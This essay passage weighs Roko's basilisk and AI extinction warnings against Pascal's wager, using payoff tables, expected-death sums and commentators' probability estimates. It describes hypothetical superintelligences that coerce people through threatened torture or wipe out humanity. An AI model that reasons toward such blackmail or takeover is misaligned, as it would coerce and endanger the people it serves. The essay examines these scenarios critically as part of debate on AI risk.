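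Roko's answer came from Yudkowsky's own work. Suppose two players must each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get $10 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. A lone defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, a player should defect, since that pays more whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy, both will make the same choice, so each can get only $10 or $1. Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, each copy should cooperate. Such an agent keeps to a policy even when breaking it would benefit it, because others are predicting the policy. Roko applied the same reasoning to threats. If people today can predict an AI accurately enough, its policy of punishing affects what they do, so it may have a reason to keep that policy later.

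Most commenters still thought the argument failed. Yudkowsky argued that this kind of cooperation requires each side to know a great deal about how the other reasons, and nobody alive knows enough about a future superintelligence. The AI would also do best to let people believe in the punishment and then not carry it out. It would have a reason to punish someone only if that person could detect a bluff in advance, and no sensible person would try to gain that ability.

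The victim can also adopt a policy of never giving in to blackmail. If the AI can predict that a person will ignore the threat, it has no reason to make one, and if it cannot predict the person that well, it cannot rely on the threat either. In a later comment on a different bargaining problem, Yudkowsky gave a numerical example of this type of policy. In his example, he thinks $5 is a fair share for the other player, who demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing. Yudkowsky accepts with a probability slightly below five in six. The demand then earns the other player a little under $5 on average, so they gain nothing by asking for more than the fair share.

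I think the most important difference between the two arguments is that ignoring Pascal's bet amounts to betting against God, while ignoring Roko's threat removes the point of making it. This defence is unproven, because nobody has shown whether agents of the kind Yudkowsky describes would resist blackmail or give in to it, and the decision theories behind them are unfinished.

### Rival basilisks

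Yudkowsky remarked in the original thread that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite aim. Roko later agreed, writing in 2020 that the many-gods objection defeats both the basilisk and Pascal's wager. The Winding Number's *Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* (2020) suggests one rival AI that tortures the families of people who did not help and another that uses a slightly different torture. Both demand the same thing as Roko's AI, so they don't undermine his argument. A rival that punishes its helpers, like the AI in Roth's story, does undermine it.

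Because the stakes are finite, the threat from such a rival is subtracted from the original threat, whereas in Pascal's table it makes the sum undefined. If the opposite AI has probability *q* and an equally bad punishment, helping is worthwhile only when (*p* − *q*) × *T* is greater than *h*. Suppose *p* is one in 500, *q* is one in 501, and the cost of helping is 1. With a punishment of 10,000, the expected benefit of helping is about 0.04, which is less than the cost. With a punishment of a million, it is about 4, and helping is worthwhile again. A large enough punishment makes helping worthwhile however slightly *p* exceeds *q*, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky found in the mugging.

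A defender of the basilisk might say that *p* is larger because an AI that punishes people for not building it encourages its own construction, while one that punishes its builders discourages it. But this assumes that threats from the future work, which is the weakest step in the argument. If they don't, the AI would be torturing people only out of spite, and it could as easily torture those who built it. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a supercomputer hates humanity for having created it.

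The objection is even stronger if the rival AIs all want to exist. Two possible AIs might each punish people for supporting the other, for exactly the reason Roko described, and a donor who has given everything to one has nothing left for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records an "ecumenical" reply on Pascal's behalf, that it is better to back some god than none. The equivalent advice, to support some AI project, fails if one of the possible AIs resembles Ellison's. Unlike Pascal's reader, a donor can find out which systems people are trying to build. That would help him estimate which AI is likely to arrive, but he would still know very little about whom it would punish.

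## AI extinction warnings described as a wager

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction usually describe a superintelligence that kills everyone, including the people who helped build it. Unlike Roko's basilisk, they don't require an AI that punishes anyone. Commentators compare these warnings to Pascal's wager for two opposite purposes. Some use the comparison to criticize the person giving the warning for relying on enormous stakes instead of evidence. Others use it to argue for caution before anyone has proof, because caution requires little sacrifice compared with the possible loss. The criticism is fair only if extinction is very unlikely. The argument for caution fails if the sacrifice would in fact be more than small.

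### The reproach, with and without Pascal

Doctorow, writing in English, criticised AI extinction warnings as a Pascal's wager. A search found no French, German, Spanish or Italian text that does the same, though several writers make similar complaints. The closest is *El apocalipsis*, an essay by Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science at the University of Málaga, published in the magazine Letras Libres in February 2026. Diéguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord regards AI as the greatest existential risk of this century and puts that risk at one in ten. He calls such calculations outlandish. He adds that Ord and those who think like him would insist on taking the danger very seriously even if the probability were much lower, because the effects would be so large. Diéguez makes the same criticism as Doctorow without mentioning Pascal.

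Diéguez objects that people on both sides speak too confidently about what nobody knows. He gives the cheerful predictions of the investor Marc Andreessen as little credit as the gloomy ones, and he doesn't offer a better figure than Ord's. His main complaint is political. He suspects a marketing strategy when technology leaders say that an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy humanity, that a well-designed one would save it, and that governments should therefore leave them free to build the second kind.

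The French journalist Thibault Prévost has a similar suspicion. According to its publisher's summary, his book *Les prophètes de l'IA* (2024) portrays rich technologists who play messiah to keep control of a tool that cannot end the world but does threaten civil society. The summary does not mention a wager. The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia called the Singularity a myth in a 2017 book, and the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi has likened belief in it to a faith. Their criticisms are similar, but neither a myth nor a faith necessarily involves a bet.

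A researcher could be guilty of prophecy without being a Pascalian bettor, or the reverse. Critics who call him a prophet are accusing him of overconfidence, because a prophet claims to know what will happen. Pascal's bettor acts because he doesn't know, and he would go on worrying however little confidence he had.

Noyon, who compares the fear of superintelligence to monotheism, also makes a more precise criticism that doesn't depend on that comparison. He grants that the people who predict extinction describe concrete cases, but says most of their examples are existing dangers made worse, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, while their conclusion is that a superintelligence will take control. Evidence that AI will worsen existing dangers is weaker evidence that a superintelligence will take control. Turrent Mena (2026) argues in *La probabilidad del apocalipsis* that people treat the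 dangers they understand as normal and turn those beyond their control, such as AI, into apocalyptic nightmares. This psychological explanation may be true of many readers, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

### Caution as a cheap bet

Derrac uses the wager as advice, though about the climate and not about AI. His friends and family all agree that people should live more ecologically, but they disagree about how urgent it is and how far to go. He suggests that they settle the matter by treating it as a bet, and adapts the usual payoff table:

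| | The climate emergency is real | It is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Bet that it is | The earth is safe for future generations: endless gain | Effort for nothing: small loss |
| Bet that it is not | Climate catastrophe: endless loss | Nothing changes: small gain |

Derrac spends much of the essay on the small loss, because his argument depends on it. Switching off lights and repairing things is common sense, he says, and buying local food or eating less meat soon becomes painless. Only a few changes, such as flying less, mean giving something up. Pascal's opponent, who feared he might be wagering too much, would want to examine those changes. The table also doesn't show that saving the climate, unlike winning heaven in Pascal's wager, depends on what other people do. Derrac knows this and wants consumers to put pressure on industry too.

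The German-language discussion paper *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015) gives similar advice about AI without naming Pascal. Published by the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, a foundation that promoted effective altruism, it states as a principle that even expensive precautions against unlikely dangers are worth taking if there is enough to win or lose. This claim is bolder than Derrac's, since he defends only cheap precautions. The paper's proposals are fairly modest, namely funding for safety research and an international collaboration modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It rejects a ban on all risky AI research as impractical, because the work would move to countries with lower standards.

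Mannino and colleagues also write that AI should be a global priority if their scenarios have a "more than merely infinitesimal" probability. Pascal's table has the same threshold, but it is too low when the stakes are finite. One chance in a sextillion (10²¹) is more than infinitesimal, but it is too small to justify reorganising world politics. The paper's case would be stronger without this threshold, because Mannino and colleagues also give reasons for thinking the chance is much higher. These include a survey of the hundred most-cited AI experts, most of whom thought that machines would probably reach human-level intelligence by 2050.

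Alteridad's *¿Qué sucede después de leer que la IA podría matarnos a todos?* (September 2026) gives the same kind of advice in Spanish. Its introduction says that nobody knows for certain whether there is really a 10% chance that humanity is doomed, but that the gravity of the risk requires people to find and pursue a greater purpose. It does not specify what they should do, so it is unclear what they would have to give up.

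*Pillola rossa o pillola blu?*, which appeared in the Italian AI and law newsletter Legge Zero shortly before June 2025, uses *The Matrix* rather than Pascal's wager to describe the choice over AI risk. It retells the scenario *AI 2027*, which has two endings. In one, companies race ahead and an AI exterminates humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, governments slow down and humanity survives. In the film, a red pill shows the hero the world as it is and a blue pill lets him keep his illusions. The newsletter's blue pill is the belief that AI needs no regulation. Because the red pill reveals the truth at once, the comparison assumes that the warning is correct. Pascal's wager was meant to avoid such an assumption, since the bettor has to live his whole life without finding out whether he was right. One Italian newsletter and one German paper can't show how commentators in either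 language usually argue.

### From the wager to risk management

Noriega and Casanovas, two researchers in Barcelona, apply Pascal by name to AI, although they write in English. They call their paper, *From the Pascal Wager to Value Engineering*, "an invitation to equanimity". It begins with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2023 testimony to the US Senate. Russell said that people do not yet understand how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, and that achieving it would therefore bring potentially catastrophic risks, including extinction. Noriega and Casanovas take this to describe an event with "an extremely large cost but a very small likelihood", which reminds them of Pascal.

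They added the small likelihood themselves. In the passage they quote, Russell gives no probability and describes what would follow if somebody built AGI. Their graph of his view has the same ambiguity. It shows the risk staying close to zero until AGI arrives and then becoming catastrophic, so the risk is small today only because AGI does not exist yet.

They accept, as Pascal did, that it is reasonable to act without proof, and they don't use the comparison to mock Russell. They propose a different bet, on finding and managing the nearer risks of AI. Like insurers and hospitals, they define a risk as the expected cost of an uncertain harmful event, and break it down into the hazard, who is exposed, what would happen to them, how likely it is, and who would be liable. If the hazard is a wrong diagnosis by an AI system, a hospital can revise its procedures, improve oversight, set up a process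 for malpractice claims and buy insurance. When a patient is harmed, it compensates the patient and learns from the mistake.

Noriega and Casanovas sort AI risks into three types, by analogy with how analysts break down share prices. Inertial risk grows steadily as people adopt the technology. Disruptive risk comes from sudden events, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. Fundamental risk comes from the autonomy of AI systems. Noriega and Casanovas's remedy for fundamental risk is value engineering, which means designing systems to respect human values.

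This is sensible for misdiagnosis, which happens often enough for hospitals to count cases and improve. It works less well for extinction, the danger they started with, because nobody would be left to file a claim, pay compensation or learn from the mistake. Only precautions taken beforehand are any use, and those still require an estimate of how likely extinction is. Share prices don't supply one, because they mostly reflect what investors hope to earn. Noriega and Casanovas mention people who expect AGI to take over within a decade, and reply that such urgency needs reining in "with equanimity", which helps in estimating the likelihood but doesn't replace the estimate.

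### Ten per cent of eight billion

The simplest reply to this criticism is that people who warn about AI do not usually claim that the chance of extinction is tiny. The writer Ozy Brennan asked people working in AI safety how likely they thought extinction was in the next ten years. They answered 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. Nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion but still mattered because the future was so valuable. Brennan's own guess of about 1% is still an ordinary probability, slightly lower than the chance that two people in a group of four share a birthday.

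Public statements from 2026 are similar. In September, *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) told French readers that a leading engineer at Anthropic put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the coming years above 10%. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gave a personal estimate that month of above 10% within a decade, although he considered current models low-risk. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

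With figures like these, the argument for caution needs only a short sum. About eight billion people are alive, and

0.10 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000,000.

With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and Brennan's 1% means 80 million. These figures are averages, not forecasts, because extinction would kill either everyone or, if it didn't happen, no one. The calculation includes no infinite quantities and doesn't count people who have yet to be born.

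The people who give these numbers could be wrong. Someone who examines the evidence and expects extinction may go to work on preventing it, while someone who is unconvinced will probably do something else, so a survey of the field will find mostly worried people. Brennan admits this, and also that a colleague's 99% can make 50% seem moderate. Even so, some of the warnings come from people inside AI laboratories, and it is unusual for the people developing a technology to say that it might kill everyone. CERN's physicists, by contrast, did not make the "almost laughable" objection that Leben says was the basis of the 2008 lawsuit to stop their particle collider.

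The calculation also shows that the advice to be cautious leaves out what caution would sacrifice. The anonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) makes the opposite bet in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction: "if no one builds it, everyone dies". wolajacy also argues that a pause would frighten investors and that the momentum now driving progress would be hard to restart.

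About 55 million people die each year. On the generous assumption that superintelligence would end all other causes of death as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would lead to up to that many deaths. If a pause halved the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, it would save an expected 400 million lives, which equals the deaths from a little over seven years of delay. A two-year pause would therefore prevent far more deaths than it caused, but a permanent one would be a disaster. Derrac's table cannot produce this result because he assumes that the loss from unnecessary caution is small, which is the point in dispute for AI.

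### A probability that nobody can calculate

Sceptics can answer that the calculation is only as reliable as the 10% estimate it uses. Kathleen Couillard examined that figure in *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* (2026), written for a fact-checking column at Quebec's Agence Science-Presse. She starts with Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who said in September that he was convinced AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Others in the industry have given figures of 0.1% and 100%. Couillard concludes that estimating the risk of something that has never happened is very uncertain, and that nobody can tell whether one expert's estimate is more reliable than another's. The summary above Pieuvre's reprint, *Y a-t-il vraiment un risque que l'IA détruise l'humanité?* (2026), accepts that AI carries real risks but says more bluntly that nobody can calculate a probability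 of extinction.

The original article's photograph shows a religious radio station's billboard announcing the end of the world in 2011. Readers can draw the comparison with religion themselves, and Couillard's argument doesn't depend on Pascal.

Her criticism is stronger than the reproach because it applies to large probabilities as well as tiny ones. Insurers know how often houses burn down because they have records of millions of houses. No such records exist for superintelligence, so Coxon's 10% measures his confidence rather than a frequency, and two careful people could reach estimates that differ a hundredfold from the same evidence.

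The right number could still be above zero, and it might not be safe to ignore the danger until somebody has calculated it. Brennan compares the situation to climate change, the ozone layer and acid rain, where industry used scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay. After joking with colleagues about a 10% chance of everyone dying before 2030, Noyon recalled the geologists who had been slow to accept that humans could affect the atmosphere because they were used to thinking in long natural cycles. He wonders whether he is making a similar mistake when he is amused by American developers who claim to be making a god in a box. The comparison with climate change is limited because climate scientists had measurements and well-tested physics before they had certainty, and researchers studying superintelligence have less of either.

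A government that can't calculate the probability of extinction still has to allow the next training run or stop it, so it is, in Pascal's word, already "embarked." Pascal's point that one has to choose applies here without any infinite prize, but it doesn't settle which way to bet. The danger is uncertain, and the benefits that wolajacy hopes for are uncertain too.

Even without an agreed figure, one can ask which precautions would be worthwhile if the probability were low. At 0.1%, the lowest number Couillard mentions, the expected death toll is still eight million. Reducing that risk by a tenth would save an expected 800,000 lives, worth 800 billion dollars at a million dollars per life. Safety research and independent testing cost far less than that, but stopping all AI development would cost far more and would need a higher probability to justify it. A sceptic can still object that the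 true figure may be well below 0.1%. The disagreement is then about evidence, which is where Agence Science-Presse began.

### Where the reproach is fair

A commenter on Brennan's essay thought it had misunderstood the critics who bring up Pascal. On this view, the improbable event they have in mind is humanity surviving to fill the future with septillions of people (a septillion is 10^24), not extinction. Some longtermists, who hold that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions, multiply the chance of that future by the number of people in it and conclude that reducing existential risk outweighs almost everything else. The commenter's view implies that a high risk of extinction makes this reasoning more Pascalian, because it makes such a long future less likely.

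The table compares the two ways of counting. To keep it simple, the last column treats the vast future as certain if humanity survives.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people alive today | Expected loss, counting a septillion future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | 500 sextillion |
| 10% | 800 million | 100 sextillion |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1 sextillion |
| 1 in a sextillion | 8 trillionths of one death | 1,000 |

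In the first three rows, the people alive today are reason enough to act. In the last, the case rests almost entirely on the future population. Nobody can tell one chance in a sextillion from one in an octillion, but the second is a million times smaller and would reduce the expected loss from a thousand lives to a thousandth of a life. Such estimates also tend to be too favourable. Someone who picks the project with the highest estimated value out of many will often have overestimated it, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The effect is worst for speculative projects, where the errors are largest.

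The criticism is therefore fair against anyone who would keep the same conclusion even if the probability were almost zero. Diéguez was right to direct it at the claim that a much lower probability would make no difference, and it also applies to the German paper's sentence about infinitesimals. It does not apply to Hubinger or Coxon, whose 10% estimate may be badly wrong but is not tiny.

A harder case is someone deciding whether to donate to the problem or work on it, because one person's effect on even a large risk is tiny. If a donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it saves eight of the people alive today on average. The donor will almost certainly make no difference, just as most voters make none to an election. But if the effects add up, a hundred million such donations would remove a 10% risk entirely, so each donation's tiny probability is a share of a large,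 ordinary one. This isn't true of Pascal's mugging, where a victim who hands over his wallet a hundred million times is still relying on the same unbelievable promise.
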